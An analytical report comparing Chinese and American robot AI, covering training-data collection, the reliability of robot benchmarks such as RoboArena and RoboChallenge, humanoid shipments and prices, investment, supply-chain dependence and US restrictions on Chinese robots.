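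China's lower wages give it little advantage at today's scale of data collection. Suppose a usable hour of teleoperation takes two hours of work, and an hour of work costs $30 in California and $6 in a Chinese city (figures chosen for illustration). Robbyant's 50,000 hours would then cost $3 million in wages in California and $600,000 in China. The difference is less than 0.25% of the more than $1 billion that Figure plans to spend on data and computing within a year. At Yao's target of 100 million hours, wages would total $6 billion in California and $1.2 billion in China, and China's lower wages would become a real advantage.

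China's low wages are less of an advantage in collecting recordings of people, which don't require a robot, because American companies can hire cheap labor abroad to make them. Anyone with a phone can contribute to Index, and people in 108 countries had downloaded the app by August. Generalist has collected data in thousands of homes and workplaces around the world.

Factories are harder to replace as a source of data, because developers can see on a working production line which cables, boxes and faults a robot will encounter. Chinese start-ups have plenty of these lines nearby. But American companies have partners too. Figure, for instance, has an agreement to film in the properties of Brookfield, an investment company that owns more than 100,000 homes.

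### What Chinese practitioners say goes wrong

Practitioners speaking at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026 were less enthusiastic about China's data than the case above suggests. Liu Lige, who heads warehouse robots at JD Logistics, said laboratory data shows parcels of standard shapes. In real warehouses, robots encounter reflective packaging, soft bags and tangled tape, and these cases determine whether a robot can do the job.

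If, as Lin and colleagues' results suggest, the hundredth demonstration in one place adds almost nothing, a hall where trainers repeat the same movement all day is an expensive way to collect data. The 600 scenarios at Shijingshan would offer useful variety if they differ enough from one another, but one building can't easily reproduce the clutter and lighting of hundreds of real homes. Figure reports that every 1,000 hours of Index contain 373 different tasks and 116 places. AgiBot World has fewer of both in its entire 3,000 hours.

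Repetition is a problem in the United States too. The Los Angeles Times article *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes an American operator who can spend eight hours a day making a robot pour the same cup of coffee. But repetition can be useful. Generalist's GEN-0 reached its highest success rates after broad pretraining and more than 550 hours of task-specific data, although the later GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data for each task. A Chinese training center could prepare a robot very well for one workstation but add little to its general ability.

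Test conditions can hide the difference. Spirit AI reports a 90% success rate for simple tasks in structured living rooms, according to International Business Times' *Humanoid Robots Are Closing In on Their 'ChatGPT Moment,' Chinese Startup Says* (2026). That rate is little evidence of how well its robots would perform in a stranger's living room. Figure's robots succeeded 56% of the time in that setting, though their tasks were different and probably harder.

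Incompatible formats are a bigger problem for China than they would be if a few companies collected all the data for themselves, because a state center is supposed to serve many customers. XYZ's experience shows how much work it takes to make a shared recording useful. Standards would help, as Xie Shaofeng's committee intends, and so would open tools. In June 2026, 89 organizations led by the OpenAtom Foundation started an open-source community for humanoid robots, Yicai Global reports. Robbyant has trained the same software on 17 brands of robot in 20 configurations, so a determined company can overcome the problem without waiting for a national standard.

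Another weakness, according to Wu Wei, the chief executive of Manifold AI, is that robot companies concentrate on collecting data and neglect the cleaning, labeling and quality checks that are routine in self-driving cars. Figure, by contrast, describes five stages of processing for Index, and says it built the system after outside suppliers failed to meet its standards. This may be an American advantage, although Figure's description of its own quality control is weak evidence that its data is good.

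China's greatest potential advantage is data from robots at work, but most of that data has yet to be collected. Robbyant's robots fill orders in two Shanghai pharmacies, and Spirit AI's work at CATL covers a narrow set of movements. Such jobs produce failures that robots can learn from, but involve few places and objects. If a thousand robots worked 16 hours a day in varied jobs, they would record 112,000 hours a week, about 11 times Generalist's pace in late 2025. No Chinese company has reported collecting data at close to that rate.

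### Could robots learn from much less data?

Gordon Cheng, the Munich professor whose robots watch people slice bread and sort oranges, doubts that robots need data on this scale. A robot that has learned the goal of a task should be able to reach it with its own movements, and that knowledge should transfer between robots more easily than a record of joint angles. Cheng thinks we may eventually be able to send a skill to different robots as a small file.

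If he is right, incompatible robot bodies and a shortage of hours of training data would both matter much less. Yicai Global's account of his talk gives no success rates, so the best support comes from other people's experiments. Figure's *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics* reports that eight hours of carefully chosen demonstrations were enough to teach its robots to handle parcels. Another example is the towel-folding data that Lin and colleagues gathered in an afternoon.

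In August 2026, Generalist published *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, which tested its model on ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. After a single demonstration of each task, lasting three to 12 seconds, the model succeeded 59% of the time without further training. With five minutes of data per task and very little training, it succeeded 83% of the time.

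Some of the model's behavior looks like an understanding of what a task is for. Generalist trained it on demonstrations of sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush. When no brush was available, the model swept with a banana. When given a dustpan, it lifted the block and tipped it into the bowl, a movement not in any demonstration. In some cases it could also repeat a task after watching a person do it by hand.

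But by then GEN-1.5 had been training for more than eight months on Generalist's huge collection, and the company found that the longer the model trained, the less data it needed for a new task. This supports Cheng's claim that a new task can take little data, but it doesn't show that a developer can skip the large collection. On present evidence, a Chinese company that wanted its robots to learn from a single demonstration would first need its own broad dataset or access to someone else's pretrained model.

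## How do Chinese and US robot models compare in tests?

No test shows that either country's robot models are better overall. Chinese models have topped several public rankings, including one that Nvidia helped build, but Google DeepMind, Figure and Generalist do not appear to have entered their newest models. The American lead is clearer in tests where a general-purpose language model controls the robot. Many other results come from the companies themselves, which choose the tasks, the rooms and the number of attempts.

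### Why robot models are hard to compare

Testing models on real robots is slower than testing language models. A lab can ask two language models the same thousand questions overnight, but a robot test needs a machine, a set of objects and a person to put everything back after each attempt. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, an essay by a former Meta roboticist, describes a competition that about 60 teams entered in simulation. The organizers briefly tested three of the entries on a real robot.

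Robots also differ in their arms, hands and cameras. If one company reports 90% success with one robot and another reports 80% with a different one, the better result may come from a better gripper or an easier task. Even the person running the test can change the result. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that the measured success rate can range from 0% to 100% with the same model, task and objects.

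To find out why, they had three groups of people test the same models on two tasks. The first group had recorded the training demonstrations and tried to set up the objects in the same way. The second had only read the instructions, and its results were unstable. The third had developed the models and wanted them to do well. This group watched where the robot succeeded and put the objects in similar positions for later attempts, which raised the success rate. A company that tests its own robot could do the same without meaning to cheat.

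A video of one success is even weaker evidence. A robot that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten attempts (1 − 0.7¹⁰), so its maker can film ten attempts and publish only a successful one.

### How much a few attempts can show

Suppose a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts, or 90%. Its true success rate, meaning the rate over a very large number of attempts, could be quite different. A common method keeps every true rate p that satisfies

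|18/20 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/20)

The right-hand side is about the largest difference that chance would produce in 95% of such tests. Rates from about 70% to 97% satisfy the condition, so the robot might fail three times in ten or only three times in a hundred. More attempts narrow the range:

| Result | True rates compatible with it |
|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 24% to 76% |
| 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% |
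| 180 of 200 | 85% to 93% |

Comparing two robots is harder because chance affects both results. If two robots each have a true success rate of 80% and each makes 20 attempts, their scores will differ by three or more successes about one time in three. A score of 18 against 15 is therefore weak evidence that the first robot is better.

These ranges account only for chance. Two hundred attempts in one kitchen give a precise success rate for that kitchen, but the robot could still do badly in another.

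### RoboArena

RoboArena, developed by researchers from institutions including the University of California, Berkeley, Stanford and Nvidia, compares robot models on real machines at several universities. In the first round, people at seven universities tested seven models (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, *RoboArena*, 2025).

Every site uses the same type of robot, a single Franka arm with a two-fingered gripper. For each test, a central server picks two models at random. The tester, who doesn't know which model is which, then arranges a scene and writes an instruction. Each model attempts the task from nearly the same starting position. The tester gives each attempt a progress score from 0 to 100, says which model did better, and explains why.

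The ranking comes from these preferences. In the simplest version, the chance that model A beats model B is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θA − θB))

where θA and θB are the abilities of the two models. This is the same curve that CAISI uses for language models, with a second model in place of the task. A computer finds the abilities that best fit all the votes. Atreya and colleagues also allow for the difficulty of the tasks, because a task that both models complete easily, or both fail completely, gives little information about which is better.

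To check the method, testers tried all seven models on every task, which took 4,284 attempts. The ranking from paired votes matched the full results better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did. About 100 comparisons were enough to rank the seven models well.

All seven models in that first round started from Google's PaliGemma or Physical Intelligence's π0, both American. A year later, the Chinese company Spirit AI was in first place. On June 3, 2026, it announced that its Spirit v1.6 had scored 1,924, ahead of Nvidia's Cosmos3-Nano-Policy with 1,881 and DreamZero with 1,763, as Feng reported. Cosmos3-Nano-Policy had led for only two days, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build*.

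Spirit AI's 43-point lead over Nvidia on RoboArena was small. If RoboArena uses the usual scale for such rankings, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds, testers would prefer Spirit v1.6 to Nvidia's model about 56% of the time. Distinguishing that from an even contest would take roughly 250 direct comparisons.

Spirit v1.6 may not have had that many comparisons. According to the essay on leaderboards, RoboArena began to mark models with few comparisons after some teams volunteered to test models but left many of their assigned tests unfinished. Spirit AI's model carried this mark, which means its position was uncertain, though there is no claim in the essay that Spirit AI gamed the ranking. The result is good evidence that a Chinese model was about as good as Nvidia's best on this robot, but weak evidence that it was better.

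A high rank also doesn't mean that a robot usually succeeds, because a model can come first by failing less badly than the others. Atreya and colleagues found that testers often preferred one of two models even when they gave both the same progress score, for example because it moved faster or more confidently.

Google DeepMind, Figure and Generalist seem to have stayed out of RoboArena. A likely reason is that they would have to adapt their models to the Franka arm. Figure, for example, designs its models for its own humanoid and has little to gain from winning on another company's arm. Secrecy doesn't explain their absence, because participants run their models on their own servers and don't have to hand them over.

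### RoboChallenge

RoboChallenge gives every model the same tasks. The Chinese start-up Dexmal runs it with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At its launch in October 2025 it had ten robots of four types. Three types have one arm and the fourth has two. Participants connect over the internet, receive the camera images and send back movement commands. To counter tester bias, Yakefu and colleagues show the tester an image of the correct starting scene over the live picture, and the tester moves the objects until the two match.

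The first set of tasks, Table30, has 30 jobs at a table, such as folding a dishcloth, plugging in a network cable and making a vegetarian sandwich. Each model gets ten attempts at each task. It earns up to ten points per attempt for progress and loses half a point for each retry. In the drawer task, for example, the robot gets two points for reaching the drawer, three for turning its gripper towards the handle, four for pulling the drawer open and one for moving its arm back. The success rate is a separate measure: the share of attempts in which the robot completed all the essential steps.

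In the first results, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 did best, succeeding in about 43% of 300 attempts. Chance could shift that figure by up to about six percentage points. The result for any one task is much less certain because it rests on only ten attempts.

π0.5 stacked bowls and turned on a tap every time, but never completed seven of the tasks, including watering a plant and wiping a table. It also never managed to press three buttons in order. The scene looks much the same after each press, so a model that sees only the current image can't tell how many buttons it has already pressed. Across all the models tested, the average success rate was 42% on simple picking and placing, 8% on tasks with soft materials and 5% on tasks that required the robot to remember what it had done.

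π0.5 did much better with more training on each task. The 43% came from training a separate copy for each task, with up to 1,000 demonstrations. A single copy trained on many tasks, with about 50 demonstrations each, succeeded only about 18% of the time.

By February 2026 the Chinese model DM0 was well ahead in this harder setting, with a success rate of 37.3% against 17.67% for π0.5, according to Wizwand's *Overall Robotic Manipulation on Table30 RoboChallenge*. The gap is far too large for chance to explain. But DM0 comes from Dexmal, which helps run the test, while student volunteers, not engineers at Physical Intelligence, had adapted π0.5 for this setting. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how well each team adapted its model.

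At a contest in Shanghai in November 2026, Robbyant gave 15 teams 48 hours to adapt the same open model to the same type of robot. The results depended partly on which demonstrations the teams recorded. One team recorded more than 100 extra demonstrations but did no better than in the first round, because they didn't match the tasks closely enough, 智东西 reports. Other teams improved more by recording the particular objects and movements that had caused failures.

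The best success rate on Table30, which tests models on real robots, rose from just over 40% to nearly 70% in RoboChallenge's first year, and the lead changed hands several times. This progress was rapid, but not all of it was towards general-purpose robots, because developers know the 30 tasks and can train for them.

Participants in RoboChallenge run their own models, so the organizers can't check which model is sending the movements. RoboArena largely shares this weakness. Yakefu and colleagues acknowledge that a RoboChallenge participant could even have a person control the robot. They encourage everyone to publish their models and code so others can reproduce the results.

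### Other rankings

Leaders change quickly on other rankings too. RoboDojo tests models on generalization, memory, precision, long tasks and unfamiliar instructions, mainly in simulation, though it also has a real-robot version. Gasgoo's *GenRobot Helps Simate Top the RoboDojo Embodied Intelligence Evaluation Leaderboard* (2026) reported on September 30 that the company Simate was first. Nine days later, the Beijing company ROBOTERA (2026) announced that its model had taken first place. ROBOTERA said it had used no additional data and no AI agents to improve its model automatically. Simate had used an automated research system, so the two results partly reflect different ways of preparing for the test.

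A robot can win a contest and still fail most of the time. Xiaomi won one at a major computer vision conference in June 2026 with a success rate of 40.89%, according to Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Robotics Team Wins Double Champion* (2026). No other entry passed 40%.

Nvidia runs a ranking called RoboLab, in which simulated robots mostly pick up and place objects. Its staff carry out all the tests, so participants can't influence them, but fewer companies take part. When the leaderboard essay appeared, Nvidia's Cosmos3-Nano-Policy was first, π0.5 was second and Spirit AI was absent. Nvidia has an interest in the results, but not all of its models do well. Its GR00T N1.6 ranks 19th of 21, and on one group of tasks it succeeded in 42 of 420 attempts, compared with 98 for the older π0-FAST from Physical Intelligence.

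NVIDIA reports that RoboLab's ranking correlates strongly with RoboArena's. If so, simulation can partly make up for the small number of real attempts, at least for simple tasks with one arm. The correlation wouldn't show that simulation can rank models at folding towels, which are much harder to simulate.

π0.5 came out in April 2025, so its second place is a sign that newer robot models haven't always been better. The essay attributes its staying power partly to the tens of thousands of hours of high-quality robot data behind it. A language model of the same age would be far down any current ranking.

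### What companies report about their own models

Companies' own tests often involve more realistic work than the public ones, but no two use the same tasks:

| Company | Task and conditions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Figure (US) | Tidying, making beds and folding towels in 30 unfamiliar homes | 56% |
| Generalist (US) | Ten short tasks, after one demonstration of each | 59% |
| Google DeepMind (US) | Picking and packing car parts at Mercedes-Benz | 96% |
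| Spirit AI (China) | Simple tasks in structured living rooms | 90% |
| Spirit AI (China) | Plugging in cables for battery tests at CATL | Above 99% |

The table is not a fair ranking, because the jobs were not equally hard. Spirit AI scored highest and Figure lowest, but Figure's robots had the hardest job, since they were working in strangers' homes. Figure also disclosed that it made 420 attempts, which puts its true rate between about 52% and 61% if chance is the only source of error.

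Spirit AI's 90% success rate in a structured living room is hard to interpret. The furniture and objects were presumably arranged to suit the robot, and Reuters doesn't describe the tasks or give the number of attempts. If there were only 20, the true rate could be as low as 70%. Spirit AI also has dozens of its wheeled humanoids on production lines at CATL and the retailer JD.com. Those robots should by now have made enough attempts to calculate a precise success rate, but their work involves only a narrow range of movements.

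Google DeepMind announced its result with Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026. A humanoid running its models picked and packed parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines in what the company called a proof of concept. A 96% success rate means one failure in 25, so on a line handling 60 parts an hour, a person would have to step in two or three times an hour. The precision of that rate depends on the number of attempts. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 99%. If it succeeded in 480 of 500, the range would be 94% to 97%.

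CATL reports a higher rate for Spirit AI's robots, but plugging in the same kind of cable all day may be easier than packing different parts. The results show that an American and a Chinese model can each do a limited factory job fairly reliably, but not how well either would do the other's job.

Generalist and X Square are both working on how quickly a robot can learn. X Square says its model can learn from a single video of a person. That would be impressive, because the model has to translate the movements of a human hand into those of a gripper, but the claim means little without a list of tasks and a success rate. Generalist's GEN-1.5 could also copy a person in some cases. No common test covers both models.

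Outside tests of Physical Intelligence's π0.5 are more useful for comparison than the company's own tests. π0.5 was the best model tested on Table30 in October 2025, but Chinese developers' models have since overtaken it there. These results probably understate what Physical Intelligence can do now, because π0.5 is an older model and people outside the company adapted it for the test.

### Where an American lead is visible

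The American lead is clearest when a language model plans the work and writes programs to control the robot. American models took the top three places in Artificial Analysis's humanoid test and hold the top two on Playground's index.

Playground's other figures suggest that this lead is recent. The best model's performance on precision tasks did not measurably improve between August 2025 and August 2026, but its odds of success then rose 21-fold in three months. Over the same three months, the share of tasks that the best model completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% on the five benchmarks Playground has followed longest. Nine of the ten highest-ranked models came out in that period. Spirit AI's first place in June is therefore a poor guide to who leads now.

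In October, however, the Chinese company Manifold AI beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 46.58 to 28.97 on RoboDojo-Agent, a version of the benchmark for AI agents, according to 雷峰网's *登顶 RoboDojo-Agent，Manifold AI 流形空间给「机器人自进化」技术路线立标杆*. Manifold AI had built its system specifically for robots, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, so the result doesn't cancel the American lead. But it suggests that a specialized Chinese system can beat a stronger general-purpose model. Four American language models also lost to a specialized model at general manipulation in the RoboColiseum simulation, although 新智元 reports that the best of them, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 76.28% overall.

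Public tests show no American lead in ordinary picking and placing with robot arms. On RoboArena and Table30, Chinese models have done at least as well as the American models tested there. Both tests use real robots and published rules, so they are better evidence than videos from either side. But they mostly cover short tabletop tasks, and the American companies with the largest disclosed datasets are largely absent from them.

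Household work in unfamiliar homes is harder to judge because Figure has published the most demanding test and there is no comparable Chinese result. Chinese robots may do worse, or Chinese companies may not have run a test on that scale, with failures counted across 30 rented homes. The missing result does not show that Chinese robots would fail, though a company confident in its robots would have good reason to run such a test.

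Outside analysts disagree partly because they look at different evidence. According to the essay on leaderboards, no model leads on every benchmark and anyone could still win, which fits the results for specialized robot models. According to the November Reuters story, American companies lead in some advanced robot AI systems, which fits the results for general-purpose models and Figure's results in homes. Neither view supports the general claim that China is behind in robot AI.

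Analysts also can't express the difference in months, as they do for language models, because they would need the dates on which American and Chinese models first reached the same score on the same test. GEN-1.5, Helix 2.5 and Gemini Robotics 2.5 appear to have no scores on the tests that Chinese companies enter, and the Chinese companies have not repeated the Americans' tests. The public rankings also use mostly fixed arms, so they don't measure how well a humanoid keeps its balance while it works with its hands.

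## Does China's lead in building robots help it close the gap?

By most counts, Chinese companies make more than nine in ten of the world's humanoid robots. So far this has done little to improve the AI that controls them, because most of the robots go to laboratories, shows and showrooms and send little useful training data back to their makers. The lead helps more by bringing in money for AI research and by making robots cheap enough to use in large numbers specifically to collect training data.

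People who expect more from China's hardware usually argue in four steps:

1. Cheaper robots lead to more deployments.
2. Robots at work record more training data.
3. More data improves the models.
4. Better models sell more robots, and the cycle begins again.

In the primer from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, VerWey describes a similar loop, in which better models also attract investors, whose money pays for better hardware. "In theory", VerWey writes, robots could then improve as computer chips did under Moore's law, becoming steadily more capable without costing more. VerWey doesn't claim that this has begun, and expects further delays.

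### Robots are getting cheaper and selling well

Unitree shipped 5,511 humanoids in 2025, ten times as many as in 2024. Its prospectus estimates that the American companies Figure and Agility, which makes humanoids for logistics work, shipped about 150 each, though neither has confirmed the number. By that estimate, Unitree shipped about 18 times as many as the two combined. Tesla had not begun selling Optimus.

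AgiBot has since overtaken Unitree, but counts of humanoid shipments for 2026 differ widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three for the first half of the year: 19,100 worldwide from Smart Analytics Global, more than 22,000 from Counterpoint Research, and more than 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance, which counted only Chinese makers. The research firm IDC later put the world total at nearly 25,000, more than five times the figure a year earlier, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). The counts differ partly because definitions do. IDC counted 5,200 AgiBot humanoids for 2025, of which only about 1,300 were full-size, according to corematter's *The Involuted Biped*, an analysis of Chinese robot makers' filings.

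Estimates of China's share of humanoid robot shipments also seem to conflict. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives the highest figure. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) uses IDC's data, but Gasgoo reports an IDC figure of 77.9%. The 77.9% is probably the share of robots that went to buyers in China, and the 95% the share that Chinese companies made. If so, about 17% of the world's new humanoids were Chinese exports, and makers outside China shipped only about 1,250.

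Prices have fallen quickly. Unitree's humanoids sold for an average of 260,400 yuan in 2024 and 166,400 yuan (about $24,000) in 2025, while sales rose from 412 to 5,215 units. Low prices probably caused much of this growth, but Unitree also credits its robots' appearance at the televised Spring Festival Gala and favorable government policy, corematter reports.

Most of the prices below come from corematter. Where a company sells several versions of a robot, the price is for the basic one. Unitree sells dexterous hands separately, and a version that researchers can program costs roughly twice as much as the basic one. Estimates for UBTech's factory robot range from $110,000 from corematter to more than $240,000 in Tech Buzz China's *Unitree Can Build the Body, Can It Build the Mind?* (2026).

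| Robot | Maker | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|
| R1, small | Unitree (China) | From $4,300 |
| G1, mid-size | Unitree (China) | $16,000 |
| H2, full-size | Unitree (China) | $29,900 |
| Figure 02 | Figure (US) | $59,000 |
| Walker S2, for factories | UBTech (China) | $110,000 to over $240,000 |
| Logistics humanoids | Agility (US) | $250,000 on average |

Chinese robots are not always cheap, as UBTech's price shows. A company that sells to factories also has to install the robots, train staff and fix problems, while Unitree leaves most of that to its customers.

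### Few of them do factory work

Price is no longer the main obstacle to factories buying robots. According to corematter's calculations, a basic G1 costs about as much as employing a factory worker in the Yangtze River Delta for a year. If the robot could do that worker's job, it would soon pay for itself, and factories would be buying it in huge numbers.

Unitree had to tell the Shanghai exchange where its humanoid revenue came from. For January to September 2025, corematter gives these shares:

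| Use | Share of Unitree's humanoid revenue |
|---|---|
| Research and education | 73.6% |
| Commercial and consumer, such as shops, shows and museums | 17.4% |
| Industry | 9.0% |

Even most of the industrial revenue comes from robots that greet visitors and give tours of company showrooms. These uses account for 50% to 70% of it, which leaves

9.0% × (30% to 50%) = 2.7% to 4.5%

of humanoid revenue for manufacturing and inspection. corematter's own estimate is 3% to 4%. If that share held for the whole year and factories paid the average price, Unitree sold only about 160 to 210 humanoids for such work in 2025. Figure may have shipped almost as many robots in total, so Unitree's enormous lead in shipments does not mean an equally large lead in robots at work.

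Other Chinese makers do more in factories. UBTech, for example, sells mainly to car and electronics manufacturers. It delivered about 1,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and has raised this year's target for its factory series to 5,000, according to *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (杨, 2026). Counterpoint found that 13% of the humanoids shipped worldwide in that half-year went to manufacturing and 5% to logistics, a total of about 4,000 robots. It found that 19% went to guiding visitors and retail, and more than 60% to entertainment, research, education and data collection.

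Factory use is growing, though a robot shipped to a factory may only be on trial. When Unitree published its third-quarter results in October, its robots were still used mainly for shows and research and were not yet on production lines in large numbers.

The Chinese government is trying to speed up the deployment of robots. In June 2026 two central government bodies told local governments and state-owned companies to deploy them, with a target of roughly 10,000 humanoids in commercial use by the end of the year, according to corematter. State buyers can put robots into real workplaces before the machines pay for themselves, which few private companies would do. But such targets can be missed by a wide margin. VerWey notes that the electronics manufacturer Foxconn announced in 2011 that it would have a million robots in its factories by 2014, but it had deployed only 40,000 by 2016.

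corematter is more hopeful because Unitree's robot dogs also began as research machines. Research brought in 68.6% of their revenue in 2022, but by 2025 commercial and consumer buyers had overtaken it, and Unitree now calls industrial use of the dogs relatively mature. The change took about seven years. Humanoids may not follow the same path, since a robot dog can inspect a power station by walking around it with sensors, while most factory jobs need skilled hands.

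### Most robots send little training data back

Selling a robot does not automatically give its maker any data. Research customers buy the hardware and develop their own AI for it, as Tech Buzz China explains. If a laboratory teaches a Unitree G1 to fold clothes, the laboratory keeps the recordings unless it decides to share them. University researchers, rather than Unitree, have produced many of the most impressive AI demonstrations on the company's robots.

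Unitree publishes much of its software, and it says in its prospectus that outside developers' improvements help it work several times faster than a company that kept its software private. It gives no measurements to support this, and American rivals can also use whatever those developers publish.

Robots that perform in shows record even less data that would help with useful work. They follow a script or a remote operator and make almost the same movements each time they perform a dance. Such recordings may help developers improve a robot's balance, but they won't teach it to pack a box.

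corematter nevertheless argues that tour guides and entertainment robots feed data collection at the customers' expense. This is partly right, because a robot in a showroom can record crowds, speech and routes through a building. But it rarely handles objects, which is where robot models most need help. Counterpoint's view that shops such as unstaffed pharmacies are becoming important places to train robots is more convincing, because robots there pick up many different products.

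Unitree's record is the best evidence that shipping more robots does not necessarily bring in more data. By the end of 2025 it had probably shipped more humanoids than any other company, but it had not collected real-world data on a large scale. Figure has shipped far fewer robots, yet it collects a huge volume of recordings through its Index app.

Cheap robots help more when a company buys them to collect data. If a robot lasts for 6,000 hours of recording, a programmable G1 at about $32,000 would add about $5 to the cost of each hour, while a $250,000 robot would add about $42. The Chinese maker Leju has put its humanoids in data-collection centers around the country. According to corematter, it supplied nearly 10,000 hours of robot data for a Chinese model that Robbyant released in January 2026.

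The roughly 4,000 robots shipped to factories and warehouses in the first half of 2026 could eventually supply training data too. If each sent back ten usable hours a week, their makers would together gain 40,000 hours a week, four times what Generalist was collecting in late 2025. But the makers would need the factories' permission, and no single company would own all the data.

### From data to better models and more sales

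Experiments by Figure and by Lin and colleagues showed that more varied data improves robot models. It is less clear that the companies with the most robots benefit most. corematter regards Chinese models' success on RoboChallenge as a sign that deployment data is helping. But Spirit AI and Dexmal, whose models took first place there in January and February 2026, are not on Counterpoint's list of the five largest makers. Galbot is on the list, but it trained two of its models on data that was 99% synthetic.

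AgiBot is a better example of the loop. One of its units has published a method for updating a model across a fleet of working robots, and corematter says the method improved the model within hours. AgiBot also has the most robots to try this on. It had made 20,000 in total by September 2026, according to *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), in which the state-run Global Times reports the company's own figures.

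Better AI models have not driven robot sales so far. Unitree grew rapidly without widely deploying its own general-purpose robot model in its products, because researchers wanted a body they could program themselves. A better model would matter much more in factories, but it would not be enough. Tech Buzz China reports that factories need machines to be available 95% to 99% of the time, while current humanoids run for about 90 minutes. It also notes that companies design factory robots differently from the start, so the agility that makes Unitree's robots good at martial arts may be a disadvantage in steady, repetitive work.

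Hardware sales help pay for AI research. In the third quarter of 2026, Unitree's revenue rose by 70% to 665 million yuan, according to *增收不增利，宇树科技第三季度净利润环比下降49.55%* (胡, 2026). Its research spending more than tripled to 127 million yuan, mainly because it spent more on robot models and computing power, and its net profit fell by 17% to 113 million yuan. Unitree can afford this spending for now, but competition may make it harder. About 90 new humanoid makers registered in China between April and November 2025, corematter reports, and prices continue to fall.

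### Investment in the two countries

Investors have also given Chinese companies money for AI. Chinese embodied AI companies raised 93.5 billion yuan (about $14.1 billion) in the first half of 2026. Unitree's share sale in August was expected to add about 6.1 billion yuan, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector*. That is well above the 4.2 billion yuan Unitree had budgeted for its four projects.

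American start-ups raised more than Chinese ones in earlier years. VerWey cites an estimate that investors put about $100 billion into robotics from 2018 onward, with roughly half going to American start-ups and 24% to Chinese ones. By that estimate, Chinese companies raised more than half as much in the first six months of 2026 as in all the years it covers. The comparison is rough, because VerWey thinks the $100 billion figure is too high and may include businesses such as self-driving cars.

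There is no equally recent American total to compare with the Chinese one. American investors have put large sums into companies that develop only the robot's brain. Skild AI raised $300 million in 2024 and $500 million in 2025, and Physical Intelligence raised $400 million in 2024. These companies can spend nearly all of this money on models and data, while much of the Chinese total goes to companies that also have to build robots.

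### Each country depends on the other

VerWey finds that no country has a complete robot supply chain of its own and that Asian and European companies largely control the supply of components. Japan's Harmonic Drive Systems has 80% of the market for the precision gears it makes, and German companies are strong in grippers. Other important suppliers include China's CATL for batteries, Japan's Sony for cameras and the Dutch company NXP for small control chips.

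China's overall share of these components is uncertain. By one estimate, foreign companies supply 75% of the components in China's robots. VerWey thinks this is too high because it probably misses unlisted Chinese suppliers that sell only in China. Unitree makes its own motors, gears and laser sensors, and buys battery cells, computers and data storage. Imports still make up about a fifth of its spending on materials.

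American robot makers also depend on China. Figure, Apptronik and Agility all buy motors, gearboxes and electronics from suppliers around Shenzhen, according to corematter. The Business Times' *Why it's nearly impossible to build a robot without China* (2026) makes the same point in its title. Distance also slows American companies, which wait weeks for a redesigned joint motor that a company in Shenzhen can get the same day. If each redesign takes three weeks to arrive, ten rounds of changes would take an American company about seven months, compared with two working weeks in Shenzhen.

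American researchers rely on complete Chinese robots too. ChinaTalk reports that academic laboratories have few alternatives because they need affordable, reliable robots that survive rough handling. Unitree began shipping abroad in 2018, and university laboratories were among the first buyers of its robot dogs. China's hardware lead therefore also helps the US, because American researchers use cheap Chinese robots to develop better robot AI.

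### What US restrictions would do

corematter describes three steps Washington took against Chinese robots in 2026. In March members of both parties proposed the American Security Robotics Act, which would stop federal agencies from buying or using ground robots from companies in adversary nations. On June 1 a member of the House introduced the GUARD Act, which would require a security review of Chinese humanoids and robot dogs. Any not reviewed within a year would go on a list that amounts to an import ban. A week later the Pentagon added Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies.

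Only the Pentagon's listing was in force when corematter wrote. Starting June 30, 2026, it bars the Defense Department from signing or renewing contracts with Unitree, and in 2027 it extends to indirect purchases. Universities and companies can still buy Unitree's robots.

An import ban would hurt American research quickly. For $250,000, a laboratory could buy seven programmable G1s or about one robot at Agility's average price. With seven robots, several students can work at once, and an experiment can continue when one machine breaks. ChinaTalk concludes that cutting off Chinese robots would almost certainly make it harder for American researchers to keep their lead in robot software. American makers would gain customers at home, and Agility supports the GUARD Act. More orders could allow these companies to lower their prices, but researchers would probably still face several years of high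 prices.

Unitree would lose sales under an American ban. It earned 43.65% of its main revenue abroad in 2025, but that figure covers all foreign countries, and it could still sell in Europe and Asia. A ban would do little direct damage to its AI, since American customers send it little training data. Over time, Unitree would lose some of the software that American researchers write for its robots, which gives other buyers a reason to choose them.

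The US could do more harm to Unitree's AI by putting the company on the Entity List, which would subject it to export controls. Unitree could then lose its supply of Nvidia's onboard computers just as it is trying to catch up in AI.

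## Have past estimates of the gap held up, and what is forecast now?

Past estimates of China's lag in general-purpose models were often wrong, some too long and others too short. In 2023 some analysts put China two or three years behind, but China passed GPT-4 within 14 months of its release. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, others expected China to catch up that year, but it didn't. Forecasts of the lag now range from about nine months to two years, depending mainly on how many chips Chinese labs can get. Many robotics forecasts give dates around 2030, but for different events.

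### Estimates before DeepSeek's R1

*Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) reviewed 26 large Chinese models. Jeffrey Ding said in an Asterisk interview that year, *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, that Chinese labs had matched OpenAI's GPT-3 about one and a half to two years after its release.

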